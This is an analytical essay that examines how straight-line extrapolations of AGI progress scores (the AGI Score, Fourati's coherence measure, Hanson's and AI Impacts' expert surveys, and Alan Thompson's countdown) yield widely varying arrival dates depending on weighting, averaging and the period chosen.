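The straight line is more defensible than its arithmetic suggests, because the total score combines dozens of abilities. Each ability improves in jumps, but if the jumps come at different times, they partly even out and the total rises fairly steadily, even though nobody can tell which ability will improve next. An insurer similarly predicts next year's claims without knowing which drivers will crash.

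Growth in computing power may also be a common cause behind the whole climb. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies which found that many AI capabilities are highly correlated with that computing power. Its steady growth could well produce a steadily growing score.

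The line also doesn't need equal steps to be useful. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* points out that a score can predict a limited outcome without measuring any single underlying ability. For example, a shop can forecast its ice cream sales from the temperature without a theory of why people want ice cream.

A quick test on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, is encouraging. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored roughly 8%, and its GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored 35%, according to the review. That is a gain of about 27 points a year. Extending the line by nine months gives about 55% for September 2026, and AGI Society lists GPT-6 Astra at 57.2%. The match makes the line look somewhat more accurate than it is, because Astra could use tools, which usually raise scores on this exam. Still, a straight line can evidently predict scores well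 for a few months in the middle of a scale.

The straight line is harder to defend over 3.4 years and all the way to 100%. The review's example of extrapolation that worked reasonably well is Moore's Law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, but a transistor count, unlike an AGI score, has no ceiling at 100%. The review also cautions that extrapolation assumes continuity and can't predict breakthroughs or plateaus. The pace of progress can also change. According to 80,000 Hours, the length of task that AI can complete in coding and related work was doubling every seven months before 2024 and every four months afterwards.

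The averaging is also weaker than you'd expect from 47 parts. Eighteen of them improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but Khoja and Hiscott trace most of the gain to only four developments, and four causes don't average out nearly as well as 18 would.

The larger difficulty is that a date for 100% depends on the last ability to arrive, and averaging does not smooth that out. If ten domains each have the same small, independent chance of being completed in any given month, the tenth takes on average about four and a half times as long as the fifth. If the first five took three years, a straight line would predict another three for the rest, but the average wait would be more than ten. With many such domains, the missing share would shrink by the same percentage every year, as in the slowest curve in the table above.

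That model is too pessimistic in one respect, because AI companies can move money and people to the remaining problems as others are solved. Khoja judged the missing abilities one at a time and gave a 50% chance that a public model would score above 95% by the end of 2028. In a later note on Khoja and Hiscott's essay, Khoja said that newer models had strengthened confidence in that forecast. The straight line reaches 95% in August 2028, so the two dates nearly agree.

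The agreement gives little support to the line, because Khoja's date depends on a breakthrough in memory and the line contains no information about one. A model with full marks in the other nine domains would still need 5 of the 10 points for memory storage to reach 95%.

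## The same results under other weights and averages

Memory storage keeps a model below 95% only because it is worth 10 points, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. If it were worth nothing, the scores would depend only on the other nine domains, which total 90 points. GPT-4 has 27 of those points and GPT-5 has 57, so their scores would be 30% and 63%, and a straight line through them would reach 100% in spring 2028 instead of January 2029. If memory storage were worth 30 points and the other nine domains shared the remaining 70 equally, the scores would be 21% and 44%, and the line would reach 100% in spring 2031.

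If memory storage makes up a share w of the total, the wait from August 2025 is

2.4 × (3 / (1 − w) − 1.9) years.

Both models score zero in this domain, so giving it more weight increases the remaining distance to 100% and slows the measured pace. At w = 0.5, the projected date is mid-2035.

Even if each of the ten weights stays between 5 and 15 points, with a total of 100, the arrival date ranges from June 2027 to June 2032. The earliest date comes from giving 15 points each to general knowledge, reading, mathematics, reasoning and hearing. The latest comes from giving 15 each to general knowledge, working memory, speed and the two long-term memory domains. With no limits on the weights, a forecaster can get any date after August 2025, because GPT-5 already has the full score in mathematics and a zero in memory storage.

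### Reasons for choosing a weight

*From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) argues that equal weighting makes a strong claim, that all ten abilities matter equally. Reynolds instead combines a judgement about which abilities others depend on with each ability's loading on general intelligence, taken from factor analysis of human test data. A loading shows how closely results on one test go with results on all the others, and is usually high for reasoning and lower for speed. The suggested weights are 14 points for reasoning, 13 each for knowledge and mathematics, 12 each for working memory and reading, 8 each for vision and hearing, 7 each for memory storage and retrieval, and 6 for speed.

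Under these weights, GPT-4 scores 30% and GPT-5 scores 64%. The line reaches 100% in February 2028, eleven months earlier than with equal weights. Reynolds calls the numbers illustrative and wants laboratories to publish an equal-weight score beside them.

Reynolds holds that a slow system can still learn, whereas one that retains nothing lacks something essential to intelligence. Yet memory storage gets 7 points, only one more than speed. This is probably because loadings describe differences between people, and nearly everyone who takes these tests can remember yesterday, so an essential ability that they share can still get little weight.

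Loadings from AI test data don't solve this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* analyses 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, code and science, and finds almost identical loadings for all five, which mildly supports equal weights. But factor analysis relies on differences between models' scores, so it can't give any loading to an ability on which every model scores zero. The pattern is also unstable. On four benchmarks, one common factor accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. Those samples are tiny, but a forecaster who took weights from such data might have had to change them halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

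A labour ministry might prefer to weight abilities by their importance to human work. The US Department of Labor's O*NET database rates the importance of dozens of abilities, including memorization, for hundreds of occupations. Like the loadings, these ratings miss the importance of abilities that nearly everyone has, since employers seldom have to choose between applicants who can form new memories and applicants who can't. Hendrycks and colleagues reject economic value as a measure of general intelligence because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions.

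For forecasting, each ability would ideally be weighted by difficulty, so that every point took the same time to gain. But setting the weight for memory storage this way would require knowing how long memory storage will take to build, and anyone who knew that could give the arrival date without extrapolating from the scores.

### Averages that count weakness more heavily

With fixed weights, a gain in one domain makes up for a loss in another at the same rate everywhere on the scale. *When benchmark inferences do not compose*, a later paper by Reynolds, treats weights as preferences that hold only over a certain range. An employer might gladly give up ten points of speed for ten of memory in an assistant that remembers nothing, and refuse the same trade once its memory is good. To express this, the exchange rate has to change with the scores. The generalized mean does that:

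M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p),

where s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores, written as fractions of full marks. It raises each score to the power p, averages the results, and then undoes the power. The lower p is, the closer the answer lies to the weakest score. Take a system with just two abilities, one at 90% and the other at 10%:

- At p = 1 the formula is the ordinary arithmetic mean, 50%. This suits a job made up of separate tasks that each need one ability, because the system can do about half of them.
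- At p = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so mathematicians use the value it approaches, the geometric mean. For two scores this is the square root of their product, here 30%. It suits a job in which every step must succeed. A 90% chance followed by a 10% chance gives 9% overall, the same as two steps at 30% each.
- At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, found by averaging the reciprocals of the scores and taking the reciprocal of the result, here 18%. It works like average speed. A driver who covers one kilometre at 90 km/h and the next at 10 km/h averages 18 km/h.
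- As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the minimum, 10%.

If any score is zero, the geometric mean, the harmonic mean and the minimum are all zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both have a zero for memory storage, so all three give both models 0%. Because the score has not risen, the formula for the remaining wait divides by zero and gives no date.

### Fourati's measure

Fares Fourati proposed a compromise in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, a paper for a 2026 workshop of the AAAI, an association of AI researchers. Instead of choosing one p, Fourati averages over all of them from −1 to 1:

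score = ½ ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1.

In practice this means calculating M(p) at evenly spaced values of p and finding the area under the curve. Fourati stops at −1 because stricter averages depend on little except the weakest domain. A single zero score would make M(p) zero whenever p is zero or negative, so the calculation replaces each zero with a millionth, which Fourati describes as a noise floor, or the least competence a test could detect.

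| Average | p | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | 27% | 58% |
| Between arithmetic and geometric | 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric | 0 | 0% | 16% |
| Between geometric and harmonic | −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Harmonic | −1 | 0% | 0% |
| **Averaged over p** | −1 to 1 | **7%** | **24%** |

Recomputing the last row from the domain scores gives 7.1% and 23.8%, so the published figures are right for their inputs. The inputs include the superseded total of 58% for GPT-5, and with 57% the result is 23%. GPT-5's geometric mean of 16% exists only because of the millionth. (It also depends on writing scores as fractions. On the 0-to-100 scale that the paper's formula specifies, the same constant would give 10%.)

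A straight line through 7% and 24% rises 17 points in 2.4 years. With 76 points remaining, it reaches 100% in 2036, or in early 2037 with the corrected total. The paper doesn't make this extrapolation, and it warns that a system with a bottleneck in an essential ability can't be described as having achieved a given fraction of AGI.

The date depends heavily on how zeros are treated. If each zero counts as 1% instead of a millionth, GPT-4 scores 12% and GPT-5 36%, and the line reaches 100% in early 2032. If zeros stay zeros, the scores are 7% and 22% and the date is 2038. The test results can't show which treatment is right, because the smallest mark in the exam is one point, a tenth of a domain, which is too coarse to distinguish a millionth of full marks from 1%.

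How the domains are divided matters even more. Reynolds notes that Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory has treated storage and retrieval as parts of one broad ability, although a 2018 revision separates them. If the two are merged, GPT-5 scores 4 points out of 20 in the combined domain instead of 4 in one and none in the other. With the resulting nine domains weighted equally, the date moves about eight months earlier under the ordinary average. Under Fourati's measure, GPT-5's score rises from 23% to 54% while GPT-4's barely changes, and the date moves nine years earlier, to early 2028.

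The measure is also poorly suited to straight-line extrapolation because its steps are so unequal. One more point in memory storage alone would raise GPT-5's score from 23% to 48%, while gaining all six missing points in vision would raise it only to 26%. Fourati presents this sensitivity as a strength, and it may be one for a developer deciding what to fix next. For a forecaster, it means that one release could raise the score by more than the whole step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did.

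### Whether strengths make up for weaknesses

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine. The case for penalising imbalance starts from this comparison, because improving one part of a machine doesn't make up for another part that is broken. They warn about a system that has amnesia but still gets an AGI Score of 90%. It would get 38% on Fourati's measure, and the lower number may be more informative to people who would have to brief the system from scratch every day.

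*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, takes a similar view of weak spots. It divides cognition into ten faculties and says that a system with a significant weakness in any of them will probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. It proposes comparing a system's performance on each faculty with that of a sample of adults who have finished secondary school. It gives no overall percentage. One of its reference points is a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties, so a system's weakest faculty in effect determines whether it passes.

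Fourati adds evidence from psychology that limited working memory or slow processing can hold back a person's reasoning. It is less clear that this applies to machines. GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics but only 4 out of 10 for working memory, a combination that would be surprising in a person.

A second piece of support is that the 24% is close to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, which were about 10% and 18% for different versions of the model. This is weak evidence because benchmark scores cover nearly the whole scale. The paper's results for GPT-5.1, a slightly newer model, range from 1% on one mathematics contest to 94% on another. The match is also unlikely to last. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, Google's Gemini Deep Think has since scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, whereas no system without memory storage can exceed 38% on Fourati's measure.

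A system can often get around a weakness in practice. ARC-AGI-3 is an interactive test in which an AI has to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. This is a modest aid, and the result doesn't show that the model could remember a client for a month. But the aid removed nearly all the model's failures on the test without changing the model itself, and any average that treats the weakness as fixed would not reflect this.

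*a bad definition of agi*, a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes the claim that some AGIs would score 100% from the claim that all of them would. Only the second claim makes every domain a requirement, and the essay rejects it, arguing that a mind could be general in some other way. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI to combine superhuman abilities in some areas with subhuman ones in others, and they reject a single linear scale of intelligence. If they are right, the balance that Fourati's measure rewards may be a human trait rather than a requirement for general intelligence.

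There is also the practical objection that a near-zero domain dominates the score. GPT-5's geometric mean is 58% over the nine domains other than memory storage, but 15% over all ten when the zero for memory storage is replaced by a millionth. The 15% mostly reflects memory storage, so a reader would learn more from the profile of domain scores.

The right average depends on the work. An AI's lack of durable memory matters little to someone who asks it separate questions, each answerable in one sitting, and the arithmetic mean describes that person's experience fairly well. The stricter averages are more accurate for a job that builds on weeks of earlier decisions, unless outside notes make up for the missing memory. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and accept that its measured intelligence then depends partly on the software around the model.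 Using their approach here would require new scores for both models.

As long as every domain has some weight, a model reaches 100% on any of these averages only by earning full marks in all ten. The finding that GPT-5 falls short therefore doesn't depend on which average is used. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* reads the definition as requiring parity across the whole profile, whatever the total. Because 100% means the same thing on each average, nearly all the dates below are forecasts of the same event, so at most one of them can be right.

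| Scoring choice | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Line reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of 5 to 15 points, earliest case | 32% | 71% | June 2027 |
| Fourati's measure, two memory domains merged | 8% | 54% | Early 2028 |
| Reynolds's weights | 30% | 64% | February 2028 |
| Memory storage left out | 30% | 63% | Spring 2028 |
| Equal weights | 27% | 57% | January 2029 |
| Memory storage worth 30 points | 21% | 44% | Spring 2031 |
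| Fourati's measure, zeros counted as 1% | 12% | 36% | Early 2032 |
| Weights of 5 to 15 points, latest case | 31% | 49% | June 2032 |
| Fourati's measure as published | 7% | 24% | 2036 |
| Geometric mean, harmonic mean or minimum | 0% | 0% | No date |

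## Researchers asked what fraction of the way their field had come

Long before there was an AGI Score, people extrapolated linearly from estimates of how far AI had come, and one such extrapolation put human-level AI centuries away. In August 2012 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, returned to a conference on probability in AI. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that over the previous 20 years the field had covered 5 to 10% of the distance from its starting point to human-level abilities, at a steady pace. A few others at the conference with 20 years' experience roughly agreed.

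If a field covered 10% of the distance in 20 years, starting from a score of zero, the formula behind the January 2029 date gives another 180 years. If it covered 5%, the formula gives another 380. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was at least a century off and perhaps many centuries. He later used a figure of two to four centuries for a typical subfield, which is 20 years divided by 10% or 5%, without subtracting the 20 years already spent.

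### About fifteen conversations

Hanson kept asking experts at conferences and private events about their own subfields until 2017. He asked them to judge each subfield as people had conceived it 20 years earlier, since anyone looking back can pick out areas that happened to do well. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists the answers in its *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014). The table below extrapolates each answer to a date, assuming progress continues at its average pace over those 20 years.

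| Expert and year | Subfield | Covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Straight line ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None | 2392 |
| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | None | 2192 |
| Wendy Hall, 2013 | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Not given | After 3990 |
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Natural language processing | 20% | Not given | 2093 |
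| Boi Faltings, 2013 | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | Not given | – |
| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | After 3990 |
| Timothy Meese, 2014 | Early human vision | 5% | Slower | 2394 |
| Francesca Rossi, 2015 | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower | 2195 |
| Margaret Boden, 2015 | None in particular | 5% | Not given | 2395 |
| David Kelley, 2015 | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster | 2395 |
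| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | Not given | – |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Language | 10% | Faster | 2196 |
| Jeff Legault, 2016 | Robotics | 5% | Faster | 2396 |
| Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Not given | After 5990 |

In *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, AI Impacts calculated a median wait of 372 years from 2020. The figure looks more precise than it is, because it comes from Mitchell's estimate in 2012 that the field had come 5% of the way in 20 years. At that rate the whole journey would take 400 years, and 28 of them had passed by 2020.

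When the fraction is small, the estimated date is very sensitive to the exact answer. Few people can judge a field's progress to within two percentage points, yet answering 3% instead of 5% adds about 270 years to the wait, and answering 7% removes about 110.

### The same question in larger surveys

In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers who had published at leading conferences how far their area had come toward human-level performance. About a fifth of those invited, 352 people, took part, and 111 of them answered this question. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), each named the area they had worked in longest and estimated what percentage of the distance it had covered between where it was when they started and where it would have to be for software to have "roughly human level abilities at the tasks studied in this area". They also said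 whether progress had been faster in the first or the second half of their time in the area.

AI Impacts extended each person's progress in a straight line to 100%, leaving out four who said their area was already there. The median arrival date was 2056, 40 years after the survey. Other questions asked directly when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer for a 50% chance was also 40 years.

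The match is less impressive than it looks, because the direct answers depended heavily on the wording. When AI Impacts asked about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the median was 90 years. When it asked for the probability of machines doing every task within 40 years, the median was 30%, not 50%. Any date computed from the fractions would agree with some of these answers and contradict others.

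AI Impacts repeated the question word for word in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and asked it again in October 2023. The later survey drew responses from 2,778 researchers, 15% of those it reached (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that the median extrapolation from the fractions now reached human level in 19 years, or 2042. The direct forecasts gave an even chance by 2047 for all tasks and by 2116 for all occupations.

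Even 19 years may be too long. In their appendix, Grace and colleagues describe the projection as years worked divided by the fraction covered, which gives the total time from start to finish. If they didn't then subtract the years already worked, the typical remaining wait would be about five years shorter.

The larger surveys also help explain why Hanson's dates were so late. He asked only people with 20 years in a field, while most of the 2016 respondents had far less experience.

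| Whose answers | People | Median straight-line date |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's survey | About 15 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the area | 8 | 2162 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 2106 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years | 69 | 2044 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 2056 |

AI Impacts offers two explanations. Newcomers may overrate recent work, or progress may have sped up, so that veterans average over a slow period that newcomers never saw. The second seems to matter more, because Grace and colleagues found in 2023 that time in the field had no significant effect on forecasts people gave directly. If veterans simply rated recent work lower, their direct forecasts would probably be later too.

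The length of the period changes the answer. Suppose a weed in a pond doubles its area every year, starts on about a thousandth of the pond, and covers an eighth after seven years. It will cover the rest in three more years. Someone who had watched for all seven years and drew a straight line would expect to wait another 49, and someone who had watched only the last two would expect to wait 19. Both estimates are far too late, and the person with more experience makes the larger error.

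### Hanson's case for asking about the past

Hanson knew that researchers asked directly tended to say 40 or 50 years, and thought their inconsistency was a reason to distrust them. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he argued that a question about AI in general invites people to think abstractly and skip the messy details. Similarly, people are confident of a happy marriage but much less sure how next week will go with the person they are seeing. A researcher who has spent 20 years on a problem and is asked how far it has come will remember every remaining obstacle. Hanson called this kind of judgment "a more reliable basis for projection".

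Experience also makes researchers less likely to overestimate an impressive result. In the 1960s, people thought a machine that could play chess could do anything. A veteran looking at AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, can list the simplifications that made Go easier than most real problems.

Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, relates the argument to research on planning. People who use the details of their own project to estimate when it will be finished tend to be far too optimistic, and do better if they look at how long similar work has taken. Asking people about the past 20 years pushes them towards the second approach.

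This is a sound reason to collect the answers, but only half of the question is about the past. Researchers know what their field has achieved, but to turn that into a percentage they also need the total distance to human level, which is as much a guess about the future as an arrival date is. Hanson's respondents disagreed widely about that distance. Faltings and Kautz thought constraint satisfaction, the problem of finding values that meet a set of conditions, had passed human level two decades earlier, while Rossi put the closely related field of constraint reasoning at 10%. Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, gave no percentage and told Hanson that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from not usable to usable. That may be the most informative answer in the survey, although it can't be converted into an arrival date.

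The sample was also small and informal. Grace notes that Hanson gathered the answers in conversation and that they agree with his own view, so respondents may have been deferring to him. Norvig, for example, answered after attending one of Hanson's talks. The eight veterans in the 2016 survey filled in a form instead and gave a median wait less than half as long, though eight people are only a weak check.

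### From subfields to a whole system

AI Impacts assumed that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. The resulting date could be too early if a necessary subfield doesn't exist yet. It could be too late if a few fast subfields are enough, since the rest could then stay at 5% without delaying human-level AI.

Many areas are also named after methods, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Grace and colleagues point out that if one method succeeds at everything, most of the others never need to reach human level. They found no particular share of areas that would have to reach that level first.

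Hanson expected slow progress on many fronts because most innovation consists of many small improvements, and he thought intelligence was similar, a large collection of tools that are each useful for only some tasks. If so, no single discovery would advance many subfields at once, and overall progress would be fairly steady. Language models turned out to be a much more general tool than this suggests. The same model can now translate, answer questions, explain its answers and solve analogies, which were separate research areas with their own specialists in 2012.

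### The constant pace

Hanson trusted the projection on the condition that AI research kept the same kinds of problems, tools, people and incentives. AI research was already changing during the survey. None of the 2012 respondents noticed acceleration. Of the four later respondents who did, Kelley dated it to the last two or three years, and Kautz and Legault to the last five. That places the change at roughly 2011 to 2013, when deep learning, the training of large neural networks, began to take over the field. The projection used a 20-year average pace, which hid the acceleration. If half of Kautz's 10% for language had come in the last five years, the recent pace would have left 90 years to go instead of 180.

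Not everyone saw a speed-up, and Meese and Rossi saw a slowdown. But in the larger surveys, 67% of respondents in 2016, 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023 said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, while 10 to 18% said the first half. Grace and colleagues, who report these figures, concluded that their straight-line projections were probably too late.

Grace suggests that a researcher used to steady percentage growth may not call it acceleration when asked about pace, even though each year's step is larger than the last. A researcher who answers "no acceleration" could then be accurately describing exponential growth, and it would be wrong to extrapolate from that answer in a straight line.

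### How the centuries estimate compares with late 2026

At 5 to 10% every 20 years, a typical subfield should have gained 3.5 to 7 percentage points from 2012 to the end of 2026. Language has gained far more. Cardie's answer implied human-level language processing in 2093 and Kautz's in 2196, yet GPT-5 earned all ten points for reading and writing in the AGI Score in 2025. The AGI Score's test may miss part of what Cardie and Kautz meant by human level, but it would have to miss a great deal for either date to be plausible.

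Hanson was most impressed at the 2012 conference by a demonstration of a program that wrote one-sentence descriptions of simple videos. Human judges found 26.7% of the sentences true and 7.9% relevant to the main event. Commercial models now routinely describe much more complicated videos.

The evidence is weaker for Dollar's and Legault's fields, because neither an essay nor a description of a video shows that a robot can pick up an unfamiliar object. No system has been shown to match people at everything, and GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage shows how uneven progress has been. Even so, the forecast of two to four centuries was badly wrong for the typical subfield.

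Hanson later brought the date forward, but only partly. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, an interview from after the release of GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E, Hanson put the median at 2150, was "pretty sure" that human-level AI would not come within thirty years, and offered to bet on it. Hanson's argument now rested instead on how little the world economy pays for AI compared with human labour. Those thirty years are far from over, but few people who follow the field closely would now take Hanson's side. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a round of revised forecasts in which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, though many sceptics remain.

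Direct forecasts have erred in the same direction. The 2023 respondents thought AI would probably take until after 2047 to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, without further human input. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that AI experts, the public and forecasters with excellent records had all expected too little progress. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic.

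A straight-line extrapolation can give a date that is too early or too late, depending on how fast progress was during the period it is based on. Hanson's respondents averaged over two slow decades, just before progress sped up, so the dates extrapolated from their answers were too late. The line from GPT-4 to GPT-5 covers a much faster period, so its date could be too early. Adding a few years to every such date to correct for hype would have made Hanson's estimate worse.

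## A public countdown that slowed near 100%, and OpenAI's 80%

Hanson asked each researcher only once how far their field had come. In *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI* (2020–2026), the Australian commentator Alan Thompson answers a similar question about AI as a whole several times a year. He leaves his old answers up alongside the news that prompted them, so anyone can extrapolate from two old entries and check what happened next.

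Thompson counts a machine as AGI when it performs at the level of a median human, and adds that it must be able to act on the physical world. The median human, in Thompson's sketch, is a 30-year-old woman in India who speaks two languages, can hold about seven items in mind and would score about 1050 out of 1600 on the SAT. She can make coffee in a strange kitchen and assemble IKEA furniture, but she can't build a house. (Thompson also gives a much stricter wording, on which AGI must match "any human, in practically every field". The countdown mostly follows the lower standard.)

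Thompson has no scoring formula. He decides how many points each piece of news is worth, guided by three landmarks: truthful answers at around 50%, a robot run by a language model at around 60%, and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's coffee test at around 80%. A machine passes the coffee test by walking into an unfamiliar house and making a cup of coffee. The countdown passed both robot landmarks because of written tests. It went above 60% in December 2023, when Google's Gemini Ultra scored 90% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and above 80% in September 2024, when OpenAI's o1 got full marks on Thompson's own test questions. A video of a robot making coffee came out that month, but Thompson logged it without adding any points.

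These choices make the countdown's scores much higher than the AGI Score's. Thompson gave GPT-4 48%, compared with 27% on the AGI Score, and gave OpenAI's o3, which he considers comparable to GPT-5, 88%. In October 2025 he objected that the AGI Score measures AI against an expert and leaves out physical embodiment. He also objected that it rests on a disputed theory of human intelligence, one of whose leading proponents calls general intelligence a statistical artefact. The first two objections reflect different definitions of AGI. The third is weaker, because the AGI Score weights ten abilities equally and doesn't use a general factor.

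### Lines with a known outcome

The countdown reached 39% in May 2022, when DeepMind introduced Gato, a single model that could play Atari games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm. It was at 64% in December 2023 and 88% in December 2024. Each row below is based on a straight line through a score and the score from twelve months earlier.

| Line drawn in | Score a year earlier | Score then | Line reaches 100% | Score when that month came |
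|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 31% | 39% | August 2030 | – |
| December 2023 | 39% | 64% | June 2025 | 94% |
| December 2024 | 64% | 88% | June 2025 | 94% |
| December 2025 | 88% | 96% | June 2026 | 97% |
| July 2026 | 94% | 98% | January 2027 | – |

In both December 2023 and December 2024, extrapolating the score gave an arrival date of June 2025. The score was 94% when that month came, and 97% a year later. A planner would have had some reason to trust the forecast, because it hadn't moved between those two Decembers.

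The missing share explains what went wrong. It was 36 points in December 2023, 12 a year later and 4 the year after, and it went from 6 to 2 between July 2025 and July 2026. Each time, it shrank to a third in twelve months. In general, if the missing share shrinks to a fraction k of itself every year, a line through the last twelve months reaches 100% after

k / (1 − k) years.

With k = 1/3, the line gave a wait of six months in December 2024, December 2025 and July 2026, and it would keep giving six months for as long as the pattern lasted.

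The exact thirds are partly luck, because Thompson uses whole percentages and the 4 missing points could as easily have been 3.5. The pattern also did not hold in 2023, when the missing share fell only from 61 to 36 points, so nobody could have predicted the later slowdown from the scores at the end of that year. If the missing share keeps shrinking to a third each year, the score will round to 100% in autumn 2027, compared with January for the straight-line projection.

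Thompson's readers tried more elaborate methods in 2023. In June, one had GPT-4 extrapolate the countdown's entries and got 18 July 2025, when the countdown stood at 94%. The same reader repeated this in December and got 26 January 2025, when it stood at 88%. Another reader's chart from October 2023 gave July 2026, when the score was 98%. The latest date, October 2026, came from a reader who fitted a polynomial in July 2023. For that date to be right, the score had to rise the last two points within three months, after taking eight months to rise the previous two.

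The December 2023 forecast used the most data and had the largest error. The countdown had just risen eight points in two months, which probably steepened the curve.

### Why the last points came slowly

The countdown gained 24 points between December 2023 and December 2024. Thirteen of them came with three OpenAI models: the video generator Sora (4 points) and the reasoning models o1 (5) and o3 (4). Robots accounted for only two, or three counting Genie 2, DeepMind's simulated worlds for training them. The countdown gained another ten points between then and July 2026, and robots accounted for eight of those.

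Thompson had effectively stopped raising the countdown for advances in reasoning. In July 2024, when Google's systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Thompson raised it by one point. A year later, models from OpenAI and Google reached gold, and Thompson kept it at 94%. Thompson also left it there for xAI's Grok 4, a leading model at the time, until AI could do more of what an average human can, such as acting through a body. Thompson now records superhuman results on a separate checklist for artificial superintelligence.

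The second decision fits the definition better, since the median human can't win a medal of any colour. The points from 2024 look generous because they rewarded abilities already well past the median, and anyone who extrapolated from them was assuming that such points would continue. The AGI Score has the same problem with mathematics, but readers can see the ceiling in its scoring rules, whereas readers of Thompson's countdown discover it only when the number stops moving.

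The IKEA test is still open. In July 2026 Thompson raised the countdown to 98% for Gemini Robotics 2, a set of DeepMind models that can control a whole humanoid robot. The robot succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. It picked things up from a shelf in 76% of attempts and from the floor in 46%. Thompson judged the bulb result still below the median human's.

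Besides robots, the countdown still requires a general method of learning on the job. In April 2026 researchers at ByteDance and Peking University published a way for a language model to adjust some of its weights while in use. Thompson called this a stepping stone to such a method, so he added nothing to the countdown. GPT-5 scores zero on a similar ability in the AGI Score.

A slow countdown therefore doesn't mean slow progress. The countdown didn't move after T-Rex, a robot system that Thompson lists for June 2026, succeeded in 65% of attempts across 12 delicate tasks, such as moving eggs and turning pages. The best earlier system succeeded in 35%.

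The last two points are also hard to date, because one person can award them at any time. A judge who has promised to be conservative has a reason to hold them back, since a mistaken 100% would be more embarrassing than a mistaken 97%. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has given an estimate for robots that serves as a rough outside check. In a podcast interview in the summer of 2026, summarised by 龙 in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, he called AGI very close but said robots were two to three years from catching on with the public as ChatGPT did. If Thompson's last points depend on something like that, they will come in 2028 or 2029.

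### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who led Tesla's self-driving software team for about five years, gave a general explanation for slow finishes in October 2025. He told Dwarkesh Patel that reliability improves in a "march of nines", in which each nine takes about as much work as the one before. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has its first nine, 99% is the second, and 99.9% is the third. Karpathy's team got through two or three nines during his years at Tesla.

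The number of nines is −log₁₀(failure rate), so each nine divides the failures by ten. The first nine adds 90 percentage points, the second adds 9 and the third adds 0.9. Progress measured in percentage points therefore appears to almost stop, even though the engineers are working at the same pace. Near the top of the scale, the march of nines is nearly equivalent to a constant rate in logits, with each nine adding about 2.3.

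Thompson's countdown has had the same shape since the end of 2023, gaining about one nine every two years. Only the shape is similar, though, because 98% on the countdown isn't a success rate. The robot that earned the 98th point failed in almost two out of three attempts to screw in a bulb.

Karpathy's argument applies more directly to the robot itself. Suppose a bookcase needs 20 parts fitted into place. Gemini Robotics 2 succeeds at precise insertion 89.6% of the time on a two-armed robot, so if the attempts are independent, it would fit all 20 parts without a failure in about 11% of bookcases. To do that for 90% of bookcases, it would need to succeed at 99.5% of insertions, which is more than one additional nine of reliability.

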